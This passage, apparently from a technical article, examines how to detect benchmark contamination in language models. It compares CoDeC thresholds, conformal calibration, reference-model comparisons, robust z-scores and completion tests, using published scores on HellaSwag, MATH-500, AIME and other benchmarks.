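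A fixed cut-off on raw probability would therefore mean different things at different lengths. Counting exact reproductions has the same problem. When the model always chose its most probable next token, it reproduced 7.54% of the 10-token continuations from training text and about 1.84% of those from unseen text, so predictability alone could account for roughly a quarter of the apparent memorisation. At 50 tokens, the rates were 0.74% for training text and 0.04% for unseen text. With the calibrated cut-offs, longer continuations gave more evidence of memorisation. The share of training passages above the cut-off, minus the false-positive rate, was 2.64% at 50 tokens and 1.06% at 10.

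Twelve of the 5,000 controls were contaminated with text from before the training cut-off, although their Wikipedia entries were newer. Ten of the twelve had some of the highest scores at 50 tokens, which raised the threshold. At the strictest setting, the test found memorisation in only 0.44% of the training passages, after the same subtraction. When Cooper and colleagues removed the twelve controls, the figure rose to 3.06%.

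Contaminated controls make the test too cautious, but badly matched controls can make it flag too many passages. If the controls are harder to predict than the passages under test, the cut-off will be too low and the false-positive rate will be higher than stated. Controls with a late publication date can still have either problem.

### What each method requires and guarantees

Setting a cut-off from the gap between seen and unseen data requires examples of both, so the evaluator needs models with known training data or has to fine-tune some. Others can then apply the cut-off to a new model without collecting anything else, which is CoDeC's main practical attraction. However, the cut-off has no stated error rate, and the evaluator has to assume that the new model and benchmark behave like those used to set it.

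Conformal calibration requires matched unseen data but no known positives, and it must be repeated for each model, scoring method and text length. It limits false positives but not misses, so a passage below the cut-off may still be memorised.

The 0.1% limit on false positives is also an average over possible sets of controls, so the cut-off from any one set can have a true false-positive rate above or below 0.1%. Cooper and colleagues, who used 5,000 controls, calculate that the rate would fall between 0.03% and 0.21% for 95% of sets that size, and would exceed 0.1% for 44% of them.

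The guarantee also does not cover a whole batch of tests. The CoDeC survey contains more than 700 scores, and a rule with a 1% false-positive rate would falsely flag about seven of 700 clean datasets on average. 5,000 controls would be enough to test only 250 candidates while keeping the chance of any false flag below 5%. Cooper and colleagues point to standard corrections that instead limit the expected share of flags that are false.

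The method suits single passages better than whole benchmarks, because a dataset-level score needs other datasets as controls. With CoDeC's two dozen unseen datasets, the lowest false-positive rate it could support is 4% (1/25), using the highest unseen score, around 60%, as the cut-off. A rate of 1% would require at least 99 unseen datasets. The datasets would also have to resemble the benchmark being tested, and a mixture of product reviews, chat logs and mathematics problems doesn't closely resemble any one benchmark.

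Cooper and colleagues faced a similar difficulty with individual books. They compared each book in Llama 3.1's training data with a newer one by the same author, and set the cut-off at the newer book's highest-scoring passage. They first had to remove older quotations from the newer book, such as the lines from Poe's "The Raven" in the control for *The Hunger Games*. An evaluator could use the newest edition of an annual benchmark as a control in the same way. But the passages in a book overlap and depend on each other, so this cut-off doesn't guarantee a particular false-positive rate.

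LLM Dataset Inference does calibrate on unseen data at the dataset level. It combines several likelihood scores and tests whether they indicate that the model is more familiar with the suspect dataset than with an unseen one of the same kind. Zarzecki and colleagues ran it on the same 32 Pile cases, flagging a dataset if a difference that large would occur by chance less than 10% of the time. It was right in 28 cases and flagged none of the 16 held-out portions, all of which CoDeC's 80% threshold had flagged. That success depended on closely matched data. When they compared benchmark splits that differed in content, the difference in content sometimes produced a false sign of training.

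## Comparing a model's score with other models' scores

A fixed cut-off does not account for how high scores normally are on a given dataset. The median CoDeC score on MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to MMLU, is 40% across the 44 models that Zawalski and colleagues surveyed. A score of 40% would be very unusual on HellaSwag, a benchmark in which a model picks the most plausible ending for a short everyday scene. The median on its test questions is 3%, and all but three of the 43 models with published scores are at 13% or below.

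Evaluators can allow for this by comparing each model with others on the same data. A high score that all models share probably comes from the dataset, for example because it mixes unrelated subjects. If only one model scores high, the dataset alone can't be the reason, and the evaluator has to look for one in the model. The argument amounts to splitting the score of model m on dataset d into three parts:

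$$S_{m,d}=a_d+b_m+e_{m,d}$$

Here a is the usual level for the dataset, b is the model's tendency to score high or low on everything, and e is whatever is specific to this model on this dataset. Memorisation of one particular benchmark would show up in e. Comparing models on a single dataset removes a but not b, so GPT-OSS 20B, which scores above 99% on everything, would be an outlier on almost any benchmark without having memorised it.

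The model's other scores help estimate b. Microsoft's Phi-4 scored 70% on HellaSwag, but only 8% on BBQ, a test of social bias, and 1% on IFEval, a test of following instructions, so it doesn't score high on everything. NVIDIA's Llama-3.1-Nemotron-Nano-8B is harder to interpret because it had the highest score of any model in six of the survey's 19 columns. It may have trained on material related to all six benchmarks, or something about its training may raise its scores in general.

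The argument also assumes that each dataset has a typical score. Zawalski and colleagues support this with eight models trained on the Pile, whose scores on most datasets clustered around a level specific to that dataset. They infer that a major outlier points to at least partial contamination. But the eight models shared a training corpus, so any text in the Pile that resembled a benchmark would have raised all their scores. Scores vary more among models with different training data. On HumanEval, a programming benchmark, the survey's scores are spread fairly evenly from 1% to 67%, so it is hard to say what a normal score would be.

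### Reference models in membership inference

Researchers first used reference models for membership inference, the attempt to tell whether a model trained on a particular text. According to *Exploring the limits of strong membership inference attacks on large language models* (2025), Song and Shmatikov were the first to train them, using ten in a 2019 study of small language models. Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues then proposed a simpler score for large models, which subtracts a reference model's loss on a text from the suspect model's loss. The score is near zero when both models have low loss on the text, and clearly negative when only the suspect model does. Later attacks need anywhere from one or two reference models to hundreds. In *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?* (2024), Duan, Suri and colleagues tested five attacks on Pythia models, using seen and unseen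 texts from the same parts of the Pile. The reference-based attack was the best overall, but its AUC for the largest model was only 0.558 on the Pile as a whole, and no attack exceeded 0.6 on any source except GitHub code. They concluded that earlier attacks probably succeeded because the unseen texts were newer than the seen ones and so differed in content.

Those results concern single texts, and dataset-level scores can do better. CoDeC also uses the model's own confidence without context as a built-in reference, which adjusts for the difficulty of each item. It doesn't adjust for how much the items in a dataset help to predict each other, so Zawalski and colleagues still recommend comparing models.

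### Choosing the reference models

They advise evaluators to include at least one model known not to have trained on the dataset, for example an older one like Pythia, and to choose reference models similar in size and architecture to the model being tested. The clean model provides a baseline score without contamination, and the similarity makes it less likely that a difference in scores reflects a difference in ability.

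It is hard to follow both parts at once. To be sure that a model is clean, the evaluator usually needs public training data that are older than the benchmark. Few models meet that condition, and the larger and newer ones meet it for fewer benchmarks, as the models in CoDeC's main validation show:

| Models | Largest model tested | Benchmarks newer than the training data |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on the Pile (Pythia, GPT-Neo, RWKV-4) | 20 billion parameters | 14 |
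| OLMo | 7 billion | 7 |
| Nemotron-H | 56 billion | 1 (AIME 2025) |

An evaluator with a recent 70-billion-parameter model and a benchmark from 2023 therefore has no clean reference of similar size in this list.

A difference in age alone can make models' scores hard to compare. On MATH-500, the two Pythia models in the survey scored 4% and 5%, while Google's Gemma 3 models scored between 10% and 17%. Newer models may have trained on more mathematics of every kind, which could raise their scores without any leak. They may also have seen some of the test problems during training. Comparing them only with Pythia can't distinguish between these explanations.

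Membership inference has the same difficulty. Duan and colleagues argue that a reference model should be trained on the same kind of text as the suspect model but on almost none of the same documents. Developers all collect as much of the web as they can, so their training sets overlap. Most of the reference models the team tried worked poorly, and combining them all didn't help. *Membership Inference Attacks against Language Models via Neighbourhood Comparison* (2023) also found that reference-based attacks are highly fragile when the reference model's training data doesn't closely match the suspect model's.

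A single clean model is also an unreliable reference. LiveCodeBench, a collection of programming problems, came out after the Pile, the dataset used to train Pythia, so both Pythia models are clean. On the benchmark's first version, the 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia scored 7% and the 12-billion-parameter one scored 31%. Qwen2.5-1.5B scored 23%, more than three times the smaller Pythia's score but below the larger one's. The smaller Pythia is closer to Qwen in size, but an evaluator who had scored only that model would not know how much clean scores can vary.

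### Larger models tend to score lower

Zawalski and colleagues recommend comparing models of similar size because large models generally have lower CoDeC scores. Their main example is NVIDIA's Llama-Nemotron family. The 8-billion-parameter model scored 66% on AIME 2024, 71% on MMLU-Pro and 76% on the first version of RewardBench, a test for models that grade other models' answers. The 253-billion-parameter model scored 0%, 19% and 17% on the same three benchmarks.

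They conjecture that large models rely more on general ability, even when their training data overlap with a benchmark. A child who sees the solution to a quadratic equation may memorise it because they can't solve it any other way, but an experienced mathematician doesn't need to. The researchers acknowledge that the two Nemotron models also differ in their training process and data. They say these differences can't account for the whole gap, but they don't report an experiment that varies only size.

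The Qwen2.5 models, which come from one developer, make a somewhat better comparison, and their scores support the conjecture only in part:

| Model | GSM8K training split | MATH-500 problems | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 99% | 57% | 60% | 10% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 68% | 70% | 62% | 6% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 70% | 71% | 64% | 10% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 45% | 68% | 61% | 6% |

The score falls by more than half between the smallest and the largest model on GSM8K's training split, which Alibaba included on purpose, but it doesn't fall on MATH-500 or AIME 2024. The two Pythia models don't follow the pattern either, since the larger one scores higher in 11 of the 19 columns and lower in five.

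Another possible explanation for the low scores of large models is that they make better use of context. A helpful example would then raise their confidence more, on memorised and new data alike. Scores on unseen data give this some support. On AIME 2025, which is newer than the Nemotron-H training data, the 8-billion-parameter version scored 31% and the 56-billion-parameter version 10%. That is a difference of about six problems out of 30, so chance may be partly responsible. If this explanation is right, a low score for a very large model is weaker evidence that it hasn't memorised the data. Duan and colleagues found that most attacks worked slightly better on larger models, which they attribute to overfitting. Large models may retain more of their training texts and still rely on them less, but nobody has shown that this lowers their CoDeC scores.

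Whatever its cause, the size effect makes some mismatches more harmful than others. When a large model scores far above a small clean one, the gap is still informative, because the difference in size would usually make the large model score lower. When the two scores are similar, the large model may have memorised more than the comparison suggests.

### Three measures of deviation

Zawalski and colleagues write that "significant deviations" from other models' scores should worry an evaluator as much as a score above 80%. They don't define a significant deviation. Three simple measures are available. If S is the score of the model under test, they are

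$$D=S-\operatorname{med}(S_{\text{ref}}),\qquad R=\frac{S}{S_{\text{clean}}},\qquad Z=\frac{S-\operatorname{med}(S_{\text{ref}})}{1.4826\times\text{MAD}}$$

D is the difference, in percentage points, between the model's score and the median score of the reference models. R is the ratio of the model's score to the score of one clean model. Z is a robust z-score, which divides the difference from the median by the spread of the reference scores. That spread is based on the median absolute deviation (MAD), the median of the reference scores' absolute distances from their median. Multiplying the MAD by 1.4826 makes it comparable with a standard deviation when the scores follow a bell curve.

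HellaSwag's test questions show how the measures behave. The median of the 43 scores is 3% and the MAD is 2 points. The deviations below are new calculations from the published scores, with all 43 models as the reference group for D and Z:

| Model | CoDeC score | Difference from median | Ratio to Pythia 1.4B (3%) | Ratio to Pythia 12B (11%) | Robust z-score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-mini-instruct | 72% | 69 points | 24.0 | 6.5 | 23.3 |
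| Phi-4 | 70% | 67 points | 23.3 | 6.4 | 22.6 |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus | 64% | 61 points | 21.3 | 5.8 | 20.6 |
| QwQ-32B | 13% | 10 points | 4.3 | 1.2 | 3.4 |
| Pythia 12B | 11% | 8 points | 3.7 | 1.0 | 2.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 3% | 0 points | 1.0 | 0.3 | 0.0 |

All three measures flag the Phi-4 models. Their scores of 64–72% fall in CoDeC's ambiguous band, so the absolute threshold is inconclusive, but the comparison shows that such scores aren't normal for HellaSwag. On the training questions, the Phi-4 models score 73–82%, while every other model scores 12% or less. Zawalski and colleagues count HellaSwag among the benchmarks on which outlying scores suggest contamination, and they advise caution with those models' accuracy results. The three models come from one developer and probably share training data, so their scores are better treated as one finding than as three. The scores also don't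 show whether Microsoft trained on HellaSwag itself or on similar text.

An ordinary z-score, which uses the mean and standard deviation, would have made these outliers look much less extreme. The three Phi-4 scores raise the mean to 9% and the standard deviation to 17 points, so their z-scores are only 3.3, 3.6 and 3.7. With the common cut-off of 3.5, Phi-4-reasoning-plus would not be flagged. A few extreme values barely change the median and the MAD.

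The robust version has the opposite weakness, because it can flag low scores when most scores are close together. QwQ-32B, a reasoning model from Alibaba, has a z-score of 3.4, just below the cut-off. Without the three Phi-4 models in the reference group, the MAD drops from 2 to 1.5 points and QwQ-32B's z-score rises to 4.5. The z-score of Pythia 12B, which an evaluator might use as a clean reference, rises to 3.6. Both models would then be outliers, although they score only 13% and 11%. Also requiring a minimum difference from the median, perhaps 20 points, would avoid such flags, though any minimum is arbitrary.

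The ratio depends heavily on the choice of reference. For Phi-4 it is 23 with one Pythia model as the reference and 6 with the other. Neither Pythia model is known to be clean for HellaSwag. The benchmark came out in 2019, before the Pile, and Zawalski and colleagues don't list it among those that Pile-trained models can't have seen.

### An audit with one clean reference

Senatorov, Vafin and colleagues (2026), in *Structural Chain-of-Thought*, used the ratio in practice. They trained small models to write out their reasoning as a graph of calculations, and ran CoDeC on their benchmarks to find out whether good results might reflect memorisation. Their clean reference was Pythia 1.4B, whose training data are older than both GSM8K and MATH, the larger collection from which MATH-500 comes. They report that Qwen3-4B's scores were three times the reference on MATH and twenty times on GSM8K.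 They also scored three other recent models:

| Model | MATH | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1.4B | 14.9% | 1.3% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 26.3% | 21.2% |
| Qwen3-4B | 45.9% | 28.2% |
| Llama 3.2 3B Instruct | 51.2% | 34.9% |
| Falcon3 3B Instruct | 70.8% | 78.1% |

The ratio and the difference rank the two benchmarks in opposite orders. Qwen3-4B outscores Pythia by 31.0 points on MATH and 26.9 points on GSM8K, so MATH looks worse by the difference. The ratios are 3.1 and 21.7, so GSM8K looks far worse by the ratio, mostly because Pythia's score on it is so low. If Pythia had scored one point higher on each benchmark, the ratio would have fallen to 2.9 for MATH and 12.3 for GSM8K. In the survey by Zawalski and colleagues, the same Pythia model scored 0% on GSM8K's test split, which makes the ratio undefined. Since clean models often score close to zero, the difference is usually the safer measure.

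The choice of reference matters even more. Qwen3-4B looks suspicious on both benchmarks when compared with Pythia, but it scores below the median of the three recent models, which are much closer to it in age and size, by 5 points on MATH and 7 on GSM8K. However, nobody knows whether those three are uncontaminated, so their scores may be just as inflated. *Exploring the limits of strong membership inference attacks on large language models* notes that calibration becomes harder with fewer reference models, and this audit used only one.

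Senatorov and colleagues conclude that much of the MATH test set is "solvable by recall", which they use to help explain why ordinary free-form reasoning, trained by reinforcement learning, averaged 61% on MATH while their own method averaged 19%. CoDeC's bands don't support so strong a conclusion, because a score of 45.9% is well inside the band for no evidence of contamination, and an untrained model would score about 50%. The score also doesn't measure the share of problems whose answers the model remembers, so the gap from Pythia's score is a good reason to investigate further but doesn't establish how much of the test the model can recall.

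The paper has more direct evidence for GSM8K. The researchers changed the meaning of the four arithmetic operations in each problem, stated the new meanings in the prompt, and otherwise left the wording unchanged. After training, Qwen3-4B's final answer matched the new correct answer in 0.2% of cases and the original GSM8K answer in 42.0%. Senatorov and colleagues attribute this to memorised answers. However, a model that ignored the new definitions and did the usual arithmetic would also give the original answers, so the result could reflect either recall or a failure to follow instructions.

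All five models had a CoDeC score of 0.0% on this altered dataset, including Falcon3, which scored 78.1% on the original problems. This is probably because every item now contains similar definitions of the operations, so one item makes the next much easier to predict. When a dataset's format pushes all scores to zero, comparing them cannot show which models have memorised the problems.

### When the references share the contamination

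A comparison can also miss contamination if the reference models trained on the same leaked text. Qwen2.5-7B scored 70% on the problems in MATH-500. Whether that counts as a deviation depends almost entirely on the reference group:

| Reference group | Median score | Difference for Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| The four other Qwen2.5 models | 64% | 6 points |
| All 32 models with a published score | 31.5% | 38.5 points |
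| The two Pythia models | 4.5% | 65.5 points |

An evaluator who matched architecture as closely as possible would pick the other Qwen2.5 models and find nothing unusual. Models in one family usually share much of their training data, so if MATH-500 leaked into one, it probably leaked into the rest. The advice to match architecture then conflicts with the advice to include a clean model.

Using every available model doesn't fix this. The MATH-500 scores have a MAD of 18.5 points, so Qwen2.5-7B's robust z-score is only 1.4. Even a score of 100% would have a z-score of 2.5, so a cut-off of 3.5 could not flag any model on this benchmark. The spread is wide because 12 of the 32 models scored 57% or more. If more than half had done so, the median would have been at least 57%. Ten of the models are Alibaba's, but giving each developer equal weight lowers the median by only 3 points.

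Membership inference may offer a parallel. In tests by Duan and colleagues on GitHub code, the loss alone gave an AUC of 0.678 for the largest Pythia model. Subtracting the reference model's loss reduced the AUC to 0.559. This could happen if the reference model had trained on much of the same code, because the subtraction would then remove the membership signal along with the effect of the text's difficulty.

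Although the Pythia models are old and small, their scores of 4% and 5% are useful because they rule out the possibility that something about MATH-500 makes every model score high. Some recent models also score low, including Llama 3.1 70B at 17% and Qwen3-14B at 14%, which suggests that modern training doesn't inevitably produce a high score. The remaining explanation is some property that the high-scoring models share, and contamination is a plausible candidate. In the completion test by Wu and colleagues, a related Qwen model reproduced more than half of the MATH-500 problems, which also suggests contamination.

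An evaluator can also avoid the problem of shared contamination by comparing a model's scores on an older and a newer edition of the same test. The four Qwen2.5 models in the earlier table scored 60–64% on AIME 2024 and 6–10% on AIME 2025, which took place after Alibaba had released the models. Each contest has only 30 problems, but a gap of about 16 problems is too large to be sampling error. Scores can also differ between editions for reasons other than memorisation. Llama 3.1 8B, for example, scored higher on the newer contest, which it can't have trained on. A one-off collection such as MATH-500 has no later edition, so the evaluator would have to find a newer benchmark and show that its problems are similar enough for a fair comparison.

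## Combining the two rules and deciding what is a red flag

Each rule catches cases that the other misses. The 80% cut-off doesn't flag Phi-4's 70% on HellaSwag, even though no model outside the Phi-4 family scores above 13%. A comparison with reference models can miss a leaked benchmark if most of those models also trained on it. An evaluator who uses both rules has to decide what to do when only one raises a flag.

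### "Either" or "both"

Zawalski and colleagues recommend treating either a score above 80% or a large deviation from other models' scores as a red flag. On their project page, they describe outliers as stronger signals than absolute numbers alone. In a November 2026 study of completion tests, Anand requires both that the model reproduce a problem closely and that models from other families fail to do so.

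An "either" rule misses less but raises more false alarms. Suppose that each rule wrongly flags 5% of unseen datasets and catches 70% of contaminated ones (invented figures), and that their results are independent:

| | One rule | Either | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unseen datasets wrongly flagged | 5% | 9.75% | 0.25% |
| Contaminated datasets caught | 70% | 91% | 49% |

If each rule has a 5% false-alarm rate and the two are independent, flagging a dataset when either rule fires gives a false-alarm rate of 9.75% (1 − 0.95²), while requiring both to fire gives 0.25% (0.05²). The "both" rule makes 1/39 as many false alarms but misses half of the contaminated datasets.

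In practice the errors are not independent, because both rules use the same score. If r is the correlation between the two rules' false alarms, and each rule has a 5% false-positive rate, then

$$P(\text{both})=0.0025+0.0475\,r,\qquad P(\text{either})=0.10-P(\text{both})$$

With r = 0.5, requiring both rules to flag a dataset gives false flags for 2.6% of unseen datasets, ten times the rate if the rules were independent. Accepting a flag from either rule gives false flags for 7.4%. With r = 1, the rules always make the same mistakes, so the second adds no protection.

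Evaluators can check for this by counting how often two detectors flag the same unseen item. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) did this with two detectors of AI-written text. Of 1.77 million human-written pages, 5,278 were flagged by both detectors, close to the 5,422 expected if their errors were independent. Their misses on AI-written text were moderately correlated, at 0.27 on one test set and 0.18 on another. Nobody has published a similar count for the two CoDeC rules, which have much more in common than two separate detectors.

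Some causes of error affect only one rule, while others affect both. A benchmark that mixes unrelated subjects can raise every model's score without making any model an outlier, so requiring both rules to trigger avoids that false alarm. A model that scores high on everything can falsely trigger both rules, and so can sampling error.

The Pile test by Zarzecki and colleagues shows how badly each rule can fail. All 32 scores were above 80%, so an "either" rule would have flagged every one, including the 16 from held-out text. Suppose the other Pythia models served as references and an outlier had to be at least 20 points above their median. No score could have met that condition, because all of them lay between 80% and 100%. The "both" rule would have raised no false alarms but missed all 16 training portions.

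### Anand's test of a "both" rule

Anand gave seven open-weight models the first 40%, 60% or 80% of each MATH-500 problem and had them continue it by always choosing the most probable next token. The continuations were scored with ROUGE-L, which here amounts to the share of the missing words that the model produced in the right order. A raw flag requires a ROUGE-L of at least 0.75. A specific flag also requires the models from other families to have a median ROUGE-L below 0.5.

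The models belong to four families: Qwen2.5, Qwen3, Olmo 3 and R1-Distill, which DeepSeek made by fine-tuning Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Math models. With 60% of each problem as the prompt, the results were:

| Model | Raw flags, MATH-500 | Specific flags, MATH-500 | Raw flags, AIME 2025 and 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 22.6% | 11.4% | 6.7% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | 14.6% | 5.8% | 3.3% |
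| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 9.8% | 1.6% | 0% |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 9.4% | 1.4% | 0% |
| Olmo 3 7B Instruct | 8.0% | 1.6% | 3.3% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 6.6% | 0.6% | 0% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 5.8% | 0.8% | 1.7% |

The extra condition reduced the total from 384 flags to 116. It removed half of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's flags and four-fifths of Olmo 3's, so the two Qwen2.5 models' share of all flags rose from 48% to 74%. It also made the result less dependent on prompt length. When the prompt was lengthened from 40% to 80% of the text, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's raw rate rose from 13.0% to 35.8%, while its specific rate rose only from 9.8% to 12.0%.

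Many raw flags came from problems with little text left to complete. If eight words are missing, six correct words in the right order are enough for a flag, but if 40 are missing, the model needs 30. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct received a raw flag on 31.5% of the problems with at most eight words left and on 5.5% of those with at least 25. For Olmo 3, the rates were 11.8% and zero. Depending on the model, between 49% and 73% of raw flags came from the shortest group. That group contains 36% of the problems at this prompt length and 73% when the prompt is 80% of the text.

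Anand had expected stock phrases to explain many of these flags. For example, "Express your answer as a common fraction" occurs 6,519 times in OLMo 2's training corpus. Before the main experiment, Anand registered a prediction that correcting for shared style would remove at least 30% of raw flags. The correction compared each continuation with the endings of other problems of similar length, and kept a flag only if the continuation matched its own problem's ending unusually well. It removed only 21% of the flags. Most of the short completions seem to be predictable from the particular problem, for instance when its last words repeat a quantity already defined. Comparing them with other models' attempts at the same problem can control for this, which the comparison with other problems could not do.

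The other three registered predictions held. Short endings received more flags, exact matches on AIME 2026 were rare, and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct still had more flags than Olmo 3 after the correction for style (19.6% versus 6.0%). None of the four predictions tested the specific flag.

The AIME problems served as unseen controls. With 60% of the text, the raw rule wrongly flagged nine of 420 attempts, or 2.1%, and with 80% it wrongly flagged 13.1%. The specific rule can't flag AIME problems more often than the raw rule, because every specific flag is also a raw flag, but Anand doesn't report how often it flags them. The fall in flags on MATH-500 could therefore reflect fewer false alarms, more misses or both.

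The control set is also small, at 60 problems per model. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's four false flags are compatible with an underlying false-flag rate between about 3% and 16%, and a model with no false flags could still have a rate of 6%.

Some evidence suggests that the flags removed for Olmo 3 were false alarms. Anand searched two public corpora for a passage of at least 15 words from the middle of each problem. Olmo 3 had a raw flag on one of the 28 problems whose passage occurred in a large web corpus, and on 16 of the 163 whose passage occurred in neither corpus. If the flags came from memory, the rate should have been higher for the problems found in the web corpus. However, the corpora only approximate Olmo 3's training data, and 28 problems is a small sample.

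The R1-Distill models suggest that the test also misses contamination. Wu and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the base of the larger R1-Distill model, completed more than half of MATH-500 exactly. Yet the distilled model has a specific flag on only 1.6% of the problems. Further training may have removed its ability to recite the problems but not the advantage of having seen them, although Anand doesn't claim to have proved this.

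The choice of reference model families also affects which problems are flagged. Of the five reference models for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, four are Alibaba's own or build on its models. If they had memorised the same problems, their completions would have cancelled its flags. Since all four have low raw rates, the effect is probably small here, but it could be large elsewhere. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* reports that every model the company tested had been trained on at least some of that benchmark's problems and solutions. A rule that requires other models to fail would miss any problem that most of them had memorised.

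### Both rules applied to the CoDeC survey

The survey by Zawalski and colleagues has 44 models, 19 columns and 794 published scores. In the new calculation below, an outlier is a score at least 20 points above its column's median with a robust z-score above 3.5. Nine scores are above 80% and 14 are outliers, but only three are both. An "either" rule would therefore flag 20 scores. Each cell of the table gives the number of scores, an example and a sensible next step:

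| | Outlier | Not an outlier |
|---|---|---|
| **Above 80%** | 3 scores. Devstral-Small on AIME 2025: 82%, median 15%. Score the model on AIME 2026 and other contests held after its release. | 6 scores. Qwen2.5-1.5B on GSM8K's training split: 99%, median 30%. Compare it with a model known to be clean. |
| **80% or below** | 11 scores. Llama-3.1-Nemotron-Nano-8B on IFEval: 57%, median 5%. Check whether the model scores high on everything, then score new prompts in the same format. | 774 scores. Llama 3.1 8B on HellaSwag: 3%, median 3%. Raise no flag, but consider whether the models could share a leak. |

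Three scores trigger both rules. Two are from Phi-4 models on HellaSwag's training questions. The third is Devstral-Small's, on a benchmark's test questions. It comes from about 30 problems, so sampling error alone could change whether it triggers both.

A rule that requires a model to meet both the absolute threshold and the reference-based criterion would miss Qwen2.5-1.5B on GSM8K's training split, even though Alibaba has said it trained the model on those questions. Qwen scores 99%, but scores on that split are so spread out that its robust z-score is only 2.4. Comparing it with a clean model would flag it, because Pythia 1.4B scores 1%.

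The same check can also make a high score less suspicious. On the project page, Meta's Llama-4-Scout scores 88% on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert questions from many subjects. Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct scores 68%, although Alibaba released it months before the exam came out in January 2025. The eight models on the page range from 51% to 88%. Much of Llama-4-Scout's score may therefore come from the variety of the questions, and the 20-point gap is better evidence about the model than the 88%.

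The Nemotron model's score of 57% on IFEval is the clearest case for adding a comparison. IFEval prompts ask for a piece of writing that meets conditions a program can check, such as an itinerary for Italy in list form, with a placeholder and no capital letters. In the paper's bands, 57% counts as no evidence of contamination. Under the project page's stricter bands, everything from 40% to 80% is ambiguous, which is still not a flag. The comparison does flag the score, because it is 52 points above the median and 55 points above both Pythia models, which can't have been trained on the benchmark.

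The gap to the next model depends on which models the survey includes. In the first version of the paper, from October 2025, Zawalski and colleagues listed 43 models, and the next-highest IFEval score was 22%. The conference version added Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking, which scored 34%. This model is itself an outlier under the rule used here, although it is far below the cut-off.

The Nemotron model also scores above the median in all 19 columns, typically by about 25 points. This general tendency could explain roughly half of its excess on IFEval. The rest might come from training on IFEval itself or on practice material in the same format. Testing the model on new prompts with the same kinds of conditions would help separate these explanations. If it scored about 57% on them too, it would probably have learned the format, whereas a much lower score would suggest it had learned the original prompts.

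Results in the largest cell, which have neither flag, can still reflect memorisation. One example is Qwen2.5-7B's 70% on the problems in MATH-500, where so many models score high that none can be an outlier. Anand's specific flags and the earlier completion test by Wu and colleagues both suggest that Qwen2.5 models memorised some of those problems.

### A fault that sets off both rules

GPT-OSS 20B is not among the 44 models. It continues plain text so badly that it scores above 99% on every dataset. On HellaSwag, its score would be about 96 points above the median, which would put it in the top left cell of the table with the most extreme value in the column. Requiring both flags or using better reference models would not help, because the problem is how this model responds to the test.

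An evaluator can discover the fault only by scoring the model on unseen controls, such as a private document or an article published after the model's release. GPT-OSS 20B would also score above 99% on those. Its benchmark and control scores would be nearly equal, so the benchmark score is not evidence of memorisation.

A milder version of the same fault would be harder to notice. If a model scored 50% on unseen text where other models scored 20%, a benchmark score of 65% could look like an outlier even though only 15 points were specific to the benchmark. Scoring the model on several unseen datasets would show how far its scores are shifted in general. These datasets should resemble the benchmark in style and length, since a model may handle short questions normally and long documents badly.

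### How many chances for a false flag

Checking many scores in a large survey creates many chances for error. If each rule has the 5% error rate used above, errors are independent and there is no contamination, 794 scores would produce about 77 false flags under the "either" rule and about two under the "both" rule. The chance of at least one false flag would be 86% even under the "both" rule.

The survey yields 20 flags under "either". Even if all of them were false, they would make up at most 2.5% of its scores, so these cut-offs are stricter than the example assumes. The flags are also not 20 separate discoveries, since eight belong to Microsoft's Phi-4 models, seven to Alibaba's models, four to one Nemotron model and one to Devstral-Small.

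The number of chances for a false flag depends on the question. An evaluator who wants to know about one model's result on one benchmark makes a single comparison. Checking one model in all 19 columns, again assuming 5% false-flag rates and independent errors, gives an 86% chance of at least one false flag under "either" and a 5% chance under "both". The project page now covers more than 60 models and more than 20 benchmarks, which could mean over 1,200 scores. A reader who picks out the most striking score has in effect searched them all.

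An evaluator can score the problems or the solutions, use one reference group or another, and measure the deviation as a difference, a ratio or a z-score. Trying several combinations and reporting the most suspicious one adds uncounted comparisons, which raise the false-positive rate just as testing more models does. Evaluators can prevent this by fixing these choices in advance, as Anand did for part of the completion study.

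### An order of work

None of these studies sets out a complete procedure. The steps below combine their advice with lessons from the cases above, and nobody has tested the resulting procedure as a whole.

1. **Fix the choices first.** Write down which text to score, the cut-off, the reference models and the deviation that will count as an outlier. Include at least one model that can't have seen the benchmark, and several from other developers.
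2. **Test the model on unseen controls.** Use recent or private text in a similar style, plus a dataset that repeats a single text. If the model scores high on these, CoDeC doesn't work for it, and the evaluator needs another method.
3. **Score the benchmark and calculate the margin of error.** If the interval crosses the cut-off, treat the result as undecided. For an annual contest with 30 problems, this will often happen.
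4. **Compare the score with the references.** Start with the clean model, which shows whether the dataset itself produces high scores. Then use the other developers' models, and allow for any general tendency of the tested model to score high.
5. **Raise a red flag if either rule does.** A red flag only calls for further checks, so a false alarm costs some work, while a miss leaves a doubtful result unexamined. In a large survey, where even these checks would be expensive, start with the scores that set off both rules.
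6. **Look for evidence of a different kind.** A search of the training corpus, a newer edition of the benchmark or a completion test is less likely to repeat CoDeC's errors than another calculation on the same scores. For completion tests, Anand advises giving at most 60% of each problem, leaving at least 15 words to complete and preferring exact matches. Anyone who wants to say publicly that a model memorised a benchmark should have this evidence, even when both rules agree.
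7. **Publish the scores that raised no flag too.** Readers need the number of comparisons, the reference scores and the results on unseen controls to judge how surprising a flag is. For models without one, the report should say that the test found no evidence of contamination, because a memorised benchmark can still score below both limits.

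## Whether a flag means an inflated benchmark result

A red flag suggests that a model relies on memorised data, but an evaluator usually wants to know how much the benchmark result overstates the model's ability. These can be very different, because a model may remember questions that it could have answered anyway. Let m be the share of the benchmark that the model has memorised, r its accuracy on those questions, and g the accuracy it would have had on them without the memory. Then

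$$\text{inflation}=m\,(r-g)$$

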